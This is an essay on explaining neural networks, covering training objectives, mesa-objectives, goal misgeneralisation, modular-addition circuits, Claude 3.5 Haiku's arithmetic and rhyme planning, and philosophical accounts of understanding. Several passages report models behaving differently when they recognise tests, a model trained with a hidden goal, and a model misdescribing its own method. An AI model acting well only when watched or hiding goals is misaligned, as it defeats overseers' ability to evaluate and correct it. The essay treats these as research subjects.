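In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in steps before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave o1 some of the tests GPT-4 had taken, and it did far better on the rare tasks. GPT-4 had scored only 3% when asked to join the second letters of a list of words, and o1 scored 99.9%. But o1 still decoded 92% of messages when the answers were most likely and only 47% when they were least likely, and it tended to use more tokens on the unlikely ones. The gap between common and rare tasks also returned in places when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1 was worse at sorting the list into reverse alphabetical order than into alphabetical order.

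McCoy and colleagues think this supports their approach. OpenAI trained o1 to reason, so it reasons well, and it presumably also had extensive training in next-word prediction, so it keeps the old bias. This explanation is reasonable, but o1's results could not easily have proved them wrong. If the bias had disappeared, they could have credited the new training, and their introduction allows for that outcome. The approach would be easier to test if they specified how much weight to give each kind of training.

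In 2023, GPT-4 counted more accurately when the correct total was a common number, such as 30, than when it was a less common neighbour, such as 29. Two papers from 2026 look at similar behaviour in much newer models. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count rows of identical items. Each model they could measure was reliable up to some length and then failed abruptly, at a median of 50 items and never later than 627. Letting the models reason first did not change the median. Past the limit, many of the wrong answers were round numbers whatever the true count, as one would expect if common numbers had an advantage. But Gemini 3.7 Flash was often exactly 100 short, and it isn't obvious why the frequency of numbers in text would cause that.

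*Pattern over Pixels* (2026) tested models on images in which one element departs from a repeated pattern. Three of the models showed their reasoning. In many cases they described the odd element, began to work out its correct value, and then gave the value that would have fitted the pattern. This looks a lot like turning "otters" into "others", although a bias towards regular patterns could have causes other than next-token prediction.

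### Why a network memorises or generalises

Networks sometimes learn a solution that isn't the best one for their objective, which makes it harder to explain them by that objective. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied why this happens. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. The researchers trained Transformers on artificial data simple enough for them to calculate the ideal predictions exactly.

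In one experiment, each training sequence is a series of coloured balls drawn from one of a fixed number of urns, with each ball put back before the next draw. The network has to predict the next colour. It could memorise the urns, work out which one the sequence probably came from, and predict accordingly. Or it could treat any mixture of colours as possible and predict from the balls drawn so far.

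Suppose there are two training urns of red and blue balls, one 90% red and the other 50%. The prompt shows three reds and a blue. Either urn could easily have produced that, so a memorising network averages the two and gives red a probability of about 0.72. A generalising network adds one to the count of each colour, to allow for the small sample, and gives (3 + 1) / (4 + 2), or about 0.67. These predictions are close, but if the balls come from a new urn with only 10% red, the generalising network's prediction will approach 0.1 as more balls are drawn, while the memorising network's can never go below 0.5.

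On the training urns, memorising almost always gives the lower loss. Even so, networks trained on a large number of urns generalise, and networks trained on a middling number often generalise at first and memorise later. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this with rational analysis, a method from cognitive science that treats behaviour as the best available solution under some set of constraints. Their main constraint is that neural networks favour simple solutions. A network that memorises has to store every urn, so memorising gets more complex as the number of urns grows. They weigh this against the gain in accuracy:

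log odds of memorising = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK

*N* is the amount of training, Δ*L* is how much lower the loss is for memorising than for generalising, and Δ*K* is the penalty for memorising's extra complexity. They estimate each strategy's complexity by compressing its code and data with ordinary compression software and taking the smallest result. Early in training, *N* is small, so the penalty outweighs the first term and the network generalises. As training continues, the first term grows and may exceed the penalty. The predicted output is an average of the two strategies' predictions, weighted by these odds.

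The researchers fit three numbers in the formula to the networks' outputs: α, γ, and an exponent β inside the complexity penalty. Without using the networks' weights, the formula matches their outputs very closely, including under training conditions not used for the fitting. When the networks had to continue a linear relationship, it accounted for 97% of the variation in their outputs on average. In a classification task it matched their outputs 92% of the time, and for the urns the rank correlation was 0.97. It also predicted that doubling the number of urns would more than double the training needed before a network switched to memorising, and the experimental results were broadly consistent with this.

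This is more impressive than the cipher results because it gets the actual outputs nearly right, whereas McCoy and colleagues predicted only which answers would be harder. But the predictions depend on more than the loss. Without the network's preference for simplicity, the theory would predict memorising nearly everywhere. That preference is an assumption about neural networks that has good support from other research but can't be derived from the objective. The theory also covers only two strategies, and the researchers checked its predictions only on sequences from the training urns.

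Other networks have learned strategies that researchers had not anticipated. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a task that a network could solve using either information stored in its weights or examples in the prompt. After long training, the network settled on a combination of the two, which someone comparing only the two obvious strategies would have missed. The paper also reports that strategies can help each other develop, so one may appear for a while even though another eventually replaces it.

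### An objective can select a system that does not pursue it

The phrase "the problem the system solves" is ambiguous. Training selects networks that do well on the objective, but such a network need not represent the objective or try to achieve it. Once the two-word spam filter is trained, the engineer can delete the logarithmic loss from her program and the filter will sort mail exactly as before, because nothing in the filter refers to the loss.

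Hubinger and colleagues drew this distinction for more capable systems in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They considered networks that are themselves optimisers, which search possible plans for one that scores well by some internal standard. They called the training objective the base objective and the network's internal standard the mesa-objective, and argued that the two can differ. A familiar comparison is evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants, yet people invented contraception to avoid having children.

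Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes a related argument about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses the reward over completing the task when it can't have both. For example, an agent trained to eat pizza would be a reward optimiser if it reliably took the reward and went without the pizza. Turner argues that training generally won't produce such agents, because reward changes the network and the agent need not come to value it. In 2023 he added a note restricting the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which make rewarded actions more likely without giving the agent a model of its surroundings to plan with.

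Not everyone accepts even the restricted claim. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an internet forum, the writer gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. One difficulty for Turner is that a simple training method may produce a network that has itself learned to plan, and it could be planning to get reward. The distinction between selection and pursuit therefore shows only that an agent might not pursue its reward, and whether it does depends on the particular agent.

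CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and then moved the coin. The agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level, dodging the obstacles as skilfully as before. It had learned to reach the end of the level rather than the coin.

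An agent that heads right can be hard to tell from one that seeks the coin, because it will run into many coins by accident. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a standard agent still collected the moved coin in about 59% of test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the small difference may come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

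### What an objective can explain without being a goal

McCoy and colleagues can accept all of this. They say that language models need only behave as if they calculated the two factors in Bayes' rule, and they place their analysis at Marr's computational level. The need to find stored seeds to survive explains the nutcracker's memory well, although nobody supposes that the bird is trying to pass on its genes. Similarly, next-word prediction can explain why a model writes "own" for "owl" even if nothing in the model represents that objective.

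This answers the objection for behaviour that the objective and the data jointly favour. In CoinRun they favoured neither candidate goal, because going to the coin and going to the wall earned the same reward in every training level. The reward therefore explains why the agent learned to jump over obstacles but not why it passed the coin. The explanation improves when the data are more varied. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and also trained an agent on levels where the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost fifth. That agent found the coin wherever it was. Someone who knew the objective and had studied the original levels could have warned that they left the agent's goal undecided, even if that person couldn't have said which goal it would learn.

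Explanations of this kind work best for tendencies across many inputs. McCoy and colleagues can predict that a model will decode ordinary sentences more often than shuffled ones, but not which ordinary sentences it will get wrong. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, found a similar limit with a different measure, the probability a model assigns to an answer given the prompt. Across the questions in a test, answers with a higher probability were often more likely to be correct, but probability was a poor guide to which of several answers to the same question was right.

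*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, was given the coded text "udnler coptzh" and told that the shift was 3. The model described the procedure correctly but answered "ranker zlmqwe" instead of "rakibo zlmqwe". Its tendency to favor likely text explains why the mistake was an English word, but not why it turned one meaningless word into English and decoded the other correctly. The model's written reasoning doesn't explain this either, since the reasoning was correct and the answer was still wrong. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes research in which cutting out half of a model's reasoning steps barely hurt its performance, so the written steps may not be what produces the answer. Explaining how GPT-4o got from "udnler" to "ranker" would require tracing what the network did with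 those letters.

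## The view that understanding requires the learned algorithm in the task's terms

OpenAI's engineers chose GPT-4o's objective, architecture and training data, but they can't tell from those choices how the model turned "udnler" into "ranker". Many researchers in mechanistic interpretability conclude from gaps like this that nobody yet understands such a model. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". On this view, someone understands a model when they know the steps it takes and can explain how those steps relate to the task.

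### Knowing the code without knowing the system

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, contrasts language models with ordinary programs. When a video game character speaks a line, somebody wrote that line into the program, and a programmer can find it. If a language model picks an odd word or makes a mistake while summarising a financial document, there is no line of code to find. Amodei repeats his co-founder Chris Olah's remark that such systems "are grown more than they are built", much as a gardener chooses a plant's species and growing conditions but can't predict where each branch will go. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* says of the company's own models: "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

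The comparison with gardening can also be used to support the other side, since people grow excellent tomatoes without knowing any cell biology. Amodei himself lists economies, snowflakes and the development of the human brain among the things that people understand in principle but not in detail, and sometimes control anyway. Lillicrap and Kording could reply that this is the kind of understanding they meant.

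Amodei's answer is about safety. Unlike a plant, a model might behave well only while people are watching. He thinks that training could produce a model that is able to deceive people and inclined to seek power, and that talking to the model is a poor way to find out, just as asking people whether they are terrorists is a poor way to find terrorists. He grants that the arguments for expecting such behaviour are vague, and in 2025 he had seen no solid evidence of it in real-world conditions. He attributes this lack of evidence to people's inability to look inside a model and catch it deceiving them or seeking power. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also describe AI systems as grown, and conclude, more harshly, that people who can only grow an AI can't make sure it ends up wanting what they intended.

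This is a good argument for looking inside a model, and also an argument for describing what one finds there in terms of the world. "Deceive" and "seek power" are words about people and what happens to them. If a researcher recovered the model's whole algorithm with every variable labelled only by a number, like item 1 and item 2 in the spam filter example, they couldn't tell from it whether the model was deceiving anyone or seeking power.

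### The explanation inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network that does well on new inputs already contains an explanation of its outputs, made up of the things it represents and the computations it performs on them. They call this the network's ur-explanation, from the German prefix meaning "original", and see the researcher's job as extracting it. They reject the picture of a trained network as an oracle that gives predictions without reasons.

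Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this with an argument from the philosophy of science. If physics were badly wrong about the world, it would be a miracle that its predictions came true so often, so physics is probably roughly right. Likewise, if nothing inside a network corresponded to anything in the world, its success on new inputs would be a miracle. The argument is weaker for networks than for physics, because a network's new inputs usually come from the same source as its training data. The CoinRun agent, for example, did well on new levels until researchers moved the coin. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also allow that some networks have memorised answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb. Such a network still has an ur-explanation, but it may be of little use to anyone who wants to learn about the task.

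An explanatorily faithful account has to match this target layer by layer. Faithfulness comes in degrees, and on its own it is too easy to achieve. A full record of the network's arithmetic on one message is perfectly faithful, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output for that input. They therefore also want an explanation to be compact and to use the features the network has learned.

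They then define a mechanistic explanation by four marks:

- *Model-level.* It explains the network itself, and leaves aside the product around it, such as the search tools or the prompts that a company adds.
- *Ontic.* The parts it names really exist in the network and aren't just convenient fictions.
- *Causal-mechanistic.* It goes from input to output step by step, without gaps.
- *Falsifiable.* An experiment could show that it is wrong.

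McCoy and colleagues' account of the cipher mistakes lacks the third mark. It explains the word "own" by the training objective, without describing what happens inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think such accounts serve a different purpose, not that they are worthless.

Finally, the whole project depends on a conjecture that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything that matters to the behaviour of a system like this, given enough time, good explanations and aids to memory. The weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that interpretability will reach a limit if even the weak form is false, but they offer no argument that it is true. They also leave open how to measure "most" and exactly which systems the principle covers. For now, the main reason to believe the principle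 is that researchers have succeeded in some cases, so the support for it depends largely on how good those cases are.

### Adding on a clock

One of the clearest successes is the explanation of a small network that adds. Its method is easiest to follow on a clock face. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 o'clock is at 270 degrees and 5 o'clock is at 150. Adding the angles gives the time five hours after nine. The total is 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

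In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer Transformer to do addition modulo 113. This is like adding on a clock with 113 hours. Whenever the total reaches 113, you subtract 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network received each number as an arbitrary token, with no indication of its size. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those, and after about 10,000 passes through them it began to get nearly all the other pairs right too.

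When Nanda examined the weights, he found that the network was turning numbers into angles. It doesn't store an angle directly. It stores the position of the tip of the clock hand, which takes two coordinates, the cosine and the sine of the angle. The network combines the coordinates of two numbers using a pair of identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

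sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*

On an ordinary clock, 9 o'clock has a cosine of 0 and a sine of −1, and 5 o'clock has a cosine of about −0.87 and a sine of 0.5. Putting these into the identities gives a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of about 0.87, which are the values for 2 o'clock.

The network still has to turn the position back into a number. It does this by giving every possible answer a score, the cosine of the angle between that answer, *C*, and the position it has worked out:

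cos(*A* + *B* − *C*) = cos(*A* + *B*) cos *C* + sin(*A* + *B*) sin *C*

The score is 1 if the two hands point the same way and lower otherwise. On the ordinary clock, 2 scores 1, its neighbour 3 scores 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 hours on the face this gets crowded. The neighbours of the right answer are only about 3 degrees away and would score 0.998, which leaves very little room for error. The network gets round this by using five clocks at once. On an ordinary clock, adding 1 moves the hand to the next position. On the network's clocks, adding 1 moves the hand by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 positions out of 113. An answer that looks nearly right on one clock usually looks wrong on another. Here are the scores of three candidate answers to 100 + 50, if all five clocks count equally (in the real network, some count for more than others):

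| Positions moved by adding 1 | Score of 37 (correct) | Score of 38 | Score of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The numbers 45 and 37 are very close together on the first clock but almost directly opposite each other on the second. The network adds up the scores and gives the answer with the highest total.

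### Testing the clock account

The description is elegant, but it could still have been wrong. Julesz's theory of visual textures was also elegant, and his own experiments contradicted it. Nanda and colleagues therefore checked each part of the network separately.

The researchers began by breaking down the vectors that the network uses to represent the 113 numbers into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any noticeable strength, and the later parts of the network used five of those. For 433 of the 512 units in the middle of the network, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the unit's activity. At the output end, a weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the roughly 1.4 million scores that the network gives to every answer for every pair of numbers.

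These are still correlations, so they also interfered with the network:

- Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse. Removing all the other frequencies made it 70% lower.
- Replacing the activity of the 433 units with the values given by their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and didn't change the accuracy.
- The account says that the output depends on just ten quantities, a cosine and a sine for each clock. When the researchers removed those ten from the units' activity and left the rest, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random.

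Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite this account as one that we might consider explanatorily faithful. A table of all 12,769 answers would fail every one of these tests. The match isn't perfect. About 15% of the units don't follow their formulas so closely, and since the network did slightly better with everything outside the five frequencies removed, it must also be doing something that the account leaves out. (Whether tests like these can rule out a rival explanation is a harder question.)

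This network is a problem for the view that the training recipe is the best understanding available. The data are just part of an addition table and the whole recipe would fit on a page, yet it doesn't mention angles. Nanda learned about them from the weights. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that theorists only later proved results that help explain why training favours this solution. It also reports that other training settings can produce different mechanisms.

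The clock algorithm does appear in other models. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

### Choosing the right terms

The waves in Nanda's network appear only when the numbers are lined up in order (0, 1, 2 and so on). The network never received that order, but the researchers had it because they knew the task was addition. If they had seen only shuffled codes in place of the 113 numbers, the waves would have been much harder to spot.

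Something similar happened with small networks that learn to multiply modulo a prime. For a while their method looked much messier, because when researchers broke it down into waves, as Nanda had done, it used every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this mess came from the analysis, because ordinary waves suit addition and multiplication has a different natural order.

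Multiplying nonzero numbers modulo 7 is equivalent to adding exponents modulo 6. The powers of 3 modulo 7, starting from 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and then they repeat. Since 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴, their product is 3⁷. The powers repeat every six places, so 3⁷ equals 3¹, which is 3. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, because 6 × 4 is 24, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. When the researchers ordered the numbers by exponent, they again found that the network used few frequencies, and that its units fell into groups, one for each frequency.

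Both analyses examined the same weights, but only one made the network intelligible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that someone interpreting a network needs a good theory of networks but only minimal knowledge of the network's subject. A person interpreting a protein model, for example, should be able to learn about proteins from it. The multiplication example suggests that an interpreter can need more knowledge of the subject than that, since the researchers had to know some number theory before they could see what the network was doing. For proteins, nobody may have the equivalent theory yet.

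*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives a general reason why it matters what a computation is about. It distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, which is the pattern of activity inside the network, from its content, which is what the representation stands for in the world. Only the vehicles have causal effects in the network, but on the paper's account the content makes sense of why one pattern leads to another. A reader who knows only that ten quantities go into certain products and sums can check the arithmetic, but she needs to know that the quantities are positions on a clock to see why the arithmetic gives the right answer.

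### Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a lot of manual work, and that their network solves one simple task with one circuit (a set of connected parts that together produce a behaviour). A commercial language model has many circuits, and most of its units respond to several unrelated things.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Using a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in a companion paper, they trained a stand-in for part of the model, with 30 million features that imitate the original units' activity and are easier to label. Then, for a single prompt, they graphed which features influence which others in producing the answer. The graph is only a hypothesis about the real model,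 so they tested it by turning groups of features up or down in the original.

For example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised the connection between the two cities. The graph showed such a shortcut, but it also showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the ones for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

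They looked at addition in the same way. To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths at the same time. One estimates the size of the total, and the other works out the last digit exactly, using features that act like entries in a memorised table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. If the first path narrows the total to between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. The model doesn't work from right to left and carry the one, as children learn to do at school, because the estimate of the size makes carrying unnecessary.

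When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This school method is correct, but the graph shows that the model used a different one. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them separately, through whatever weight changes improved its predictions. This is a small example of Amodei's worry about asking a system about itself, although nothing here suggests that the model was trying to mislead anyone.

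The two-path account is in the task's terms, since "ends in 5" and "about 92" are facts about numbers. But knowing the task wouldn't have been enough to guess that the model used these two paths. Someone who knew how people add would probably have guessed that it carried digits, and the model's answer would have seemed to confirm that wrong guess.

The training objective can mislead in a similar way. Lindsey and colleagues found that a model trained to predict one token at a time can plan a rhyme before it starts a line, although its objective might suggest that it looks for one only at the end. Given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break between the two, and changing them there changed which word was likely to come last. The researchers found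 such features in about half of the poems they examined. McCoy and colleagues could still say that the objective explains why planning is useful, because people plan their rhymes and a model that does the same will predict their words better. But no one could have learned from the objective whether this model plans, or where in the line it does so.

### How much of a large model researchers have explained

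Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and the researchers call them a biased sample. They say that even in those cases, the explanation captures only a small fraction of what the model does. Because the method takes as given the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on the earlier ones, a graph can't show why the model attended to one word rather than another. Wherever the stand-in fails to match the original, the graph also contains an error node that has no interpretation.

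Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024, and believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more. If so, the company had found about 3% of the model's features at best. After finding a feature, researchers still have to work out how it interacts with the others.

As of late 2026, the share of a large model that researchers have explained is clearly small, though nobody has a reliable figure for it. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, observed that most research in the field covers only part of the work, such as locating one feature or one circuit. A year later, Barez and colleagues write that people still don't understand how neural networks work. They warn that the "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it may widen as models grow.

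These numbers are more discouraging for some purposes than for others. Anthropic's stated goal for 2027 is to use interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model, which Amodei compares to a brain scan. A doctor can find a tumour on a scan without knowing how the patient remembers her own name. Similarly, a test for deceit would need a sound account of whatever produces deceit in that model, but it could work even if nearly everything else in the model, including how it adds, remained unexplained.

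## The view that the right explanation depends on the question

A surgeon looking for a tumour and a psychologist studying memory need different information about the same brain. Some philosophers think that people who study a trained network likewise need whichever description answers their question. On this view, no particular description is required for understanding the network apart from any question.

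*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik 2019) starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity. A system is opaque to a person at a particular time if she doesn't know everything about it that is relevant to her. The same system can therefore be opaque to an engineer and transparent to a clerk, and Zednik concludes that there are many black box problems.

His main example is a system that estimates how risky it would be to lend someone money. It learns from earlier borrowers' details and whether they repaid. Zednik sorts the questions people ask about it by Marr's levels, with two questions at the top level:

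| Question | Level | Who usually asks | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it do? | Computational | The clerk who enters applications | Dates of birth go in as year, month, day, and a risk score comes out |
| Why does it do that? | Computational | Loan officers, applicants, regulators | People with low incomes repay less often |
| How does it do it? | Algorithmic | Software engineers | It sorts applicants into categories of its own, such as "foolhardy" |
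| Where does it do it? | Implementation | Hardware engineers, sometimes regulators | On computers in a country with different privacy laws |

In Zednik's sense, answering a "why" question means showing that the system's behaviour matches some regularity in the world. He illustrates this with a probably untrue story about a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. All the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the enemy ones under cloud, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Someone with a complete list of its outputs would know what it did, but would not know why without seeing that the outputs matched the weather.

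Answering a "how" question requires looking inside the system. Zednik describes an experiment on networks that work out sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), reading from left to right. If a network finishes each bracket before using the result, it should hold −1 after reading the 3. If it keeps a running total and flips the signs as needed, it should hold 6. The researchers trained a second network to read the intermediate value from the first one's activity, and the values fitted the running total better.

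Zednik's view implicitly favours task descriptions. Loan officers, applicants and regulators all ask why a lending system made its decision, and the answers have to mention things like income and repayment. Most of the people affected by the system therefore need an explanation in terms of its task, though they may not need to look inside the system.

### One refused loan

Suppose a bank's system scores loan applicants with a simple formula. It starts each applicant at 0.90 and subtracts 0.01 for every £1,000 of income. It adds 0.10 for a recent missed payment, and 0.12 for living in a district where many earlier borrowers defaulted. The bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.75. An applicant from such a district earns £32,000 and has recently missed a payment, so she scores 0.90 − 0.32 + 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.80, and the bank turns her down.

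A loan applicant asks why she was refused. Without the missed payment, she would have scored 0.70 and got the loan. She would also have got it if she had lived elsewhere (0.68) or earned £5,000 more (0.75). All three explanations are correct. The one about income might help her apply again, while her lawyer would be more interested in the one about her address.

If she asks why the bank has a system that works this way, the best answer is about training. Borrowers from her district had defaulted more often than their incomes and payment records would suggest, so giving the district a weight lowered the training loss. An engineer would find this informative, but it wouldn't help the applicant get a loan.

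A regulator asks whether the system is fair. The formula doesn't include place of birth, but the district could stand in for it if many residents are immigrants. To find out, the regulator needs to know how often the bank refuses people from different groups and how often those people would have repaid. The second figure is hard to get, because the bank only learns whether someone repays if it lends to them. The regulator also needs a standard of fairness, which has to come from law or ethics.

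The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people often want interpretability as a means to another end, such as avoiding discrimination, and that there may be other ways to achieve that end. The regulator could send the bank pairs of applications that are identical except for the address and compare the scores. This would work even if nobody could read the formula. But such an audit tests only the differences the regulator thinks of, and a complicated system may treat people differently because of some other combination of details.

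Finally, the bank's managers ask whether the system will still work next year. Suppose people in the district defaulted because of the closure of a factory that is about to reopen. Anyone who has the formula can calculate next year's scores exactly and see that the district will still add 0.12. But to see that this addition will no longer be justified, they also need to know why people defaulted.

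### Understanding a model and understanding the world

The bank understands its formula completely but doesn't understand why people default. Conversely, Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that scientists can use a model to understand something in the world without knowing much about how the model works.

She begins with a simple model by Thomas Schelling, who wanted to know whether neighbourhoods could become segregated through individual preferences alone, without racist institutions. He put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved a coin to the nearest free square whenever more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. The board ended up segregated. This explained how segregation could happen, but not why any actual city was segregated. Years later, researchers found some limited evidence that people's preferences affect where they move.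 This made the model a better explanation of real cities, even though the model hadn't changed.

Sullivan calls a lack of evidence connecting a model to the world *link uncertainty*. She argues that link uncertainty, rather than opacity, is the main thing that stops scientists from learning about the world from neural networks. She supports this by comparing three networks that she considers about equally opaque.

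The first, Deep Patient, learned from the medical records of over 700,000 people to predict which of 78 conditions a patient would develop. It was about 15% more accurate than competing methods, and was surprisingly good at predicting schizophrenia. Joel Dudley, one of its makers, said, "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy to predict. The researchers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test was little indication of a patient's risk. This suggests that the network relied partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, as well as on signs of disease. Sullivan thinks Deep Patient shows that such predictions are possible and suggests hypotheses for doctors to investigate, but doesn't yet explain why people fall ill.

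The second network identifies melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs of moles. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the link is much stronger. Sullivan thinks doctors can use the network to understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. This applies mainly to white patients, because most of the training pictures showed white skin.

The third network predicted people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five pictures each of a gay man and a straight man, it correctly distinguished them 91% of the time, and 83% of the time for women. Its makers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth affect both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But they acknowledged that the network also responded to grooming and to the way people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with those hormones.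 Sullivan argues that the network therefore can't explain where sexual orientation comes from, however accurate it is.

Other philosophers have replied that scientists do need to know more about how these networks work. Sullivan compares not knowing a network's details to not knowing how a climate model calculates factorials, such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. A climate scientist needn't care which of several ways the programmer chose to do the calculation. Her critics point out that the scientist knows what a factorial is, whereas nobody has a similar definition of the function that an image classifier computes. Even for pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, each black or white, there are about 10²³⁶ possible inputs, and researchers have checked the network's answers on only a tiny fraction of them.

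The critics also argue that a network can make good predictions for the wrong reasons. For example, models trained on the records of pneumonia patients learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying. Asthmatic patients had done better because hospitals gave them more intensive care. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to send home would have put asthmatic patients in danger. Accuracy on past patients isn't enough to explain who is at risk, and doctors wouldn't know about the problem unless they found out what the model had learned about asthma.

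Sullivan could call this link uncertainty, since the problem is how the model relates to real patients. But finding the problem requires knowing something about the model, as it does in her own examples. Her case against the dating-photograph network depends on knowing that it responds to grooming, and her doubts about Deep Patient depend on a guess about how it uses medical tests. In later work, Sullivan writes that what matters is the "higher-level abstract features" a model relies on, rather than its inner details. That seems right, and it brings her quite close to her critics. A scientist can usually ignore the individual weights, but has to know which features the model uses and whether they are connected to the phenomenon in the right way.

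The two sides also mean different things by "understanding". The critics grant that a network can suggest where to look for an explanation, and that knowing which things are correlated is a kind of understanding, but they deny that this amounts to knowing why something happens. Jensen (2025) reports in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* that Sullivan's view has become common, and proposes treating these networks as phenomenological models, which describe a pattern but are not meant to identify its causes.

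### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have had a similar argument about how much they need to know. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) called this an awkward time for the field, with growing successes but also a good deal of scepticism and outright dismissal from other researchers. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. This was a notable change of mind for Nanda, who had worked out the clock algorithm described earlier. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

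*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that its team now judges its work by whether it helps with a task whose results can be measured. One example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which give the model opportunities to behave badly. The model's rate of bad behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0% because it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern connected with being tested. When they subtracted this pattern from the activations as the model ran, it behaved badly about 8% of the time. The researchers learned something important about the tests with only a very incomplete idea of what was happening inside the model.

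The team call such problems *proxy tasks*, because the models that worry them most don't exist yet. A proxy task can also test how well researchers understand a model. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who hadn't been told the goal tried to discover it.

The change followed disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. These networks learn to rewrite another network's activations as a combination of features, using only a few at a time, and researchers hope that each feature will mean something to a person. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on them, measuring progress by how accurately the features reproduced the original activations and how few features were needed. Some designs improved on these measures, but it wasn't clear how useful the improvement was, because nobody knew how small the remaining error had to be.

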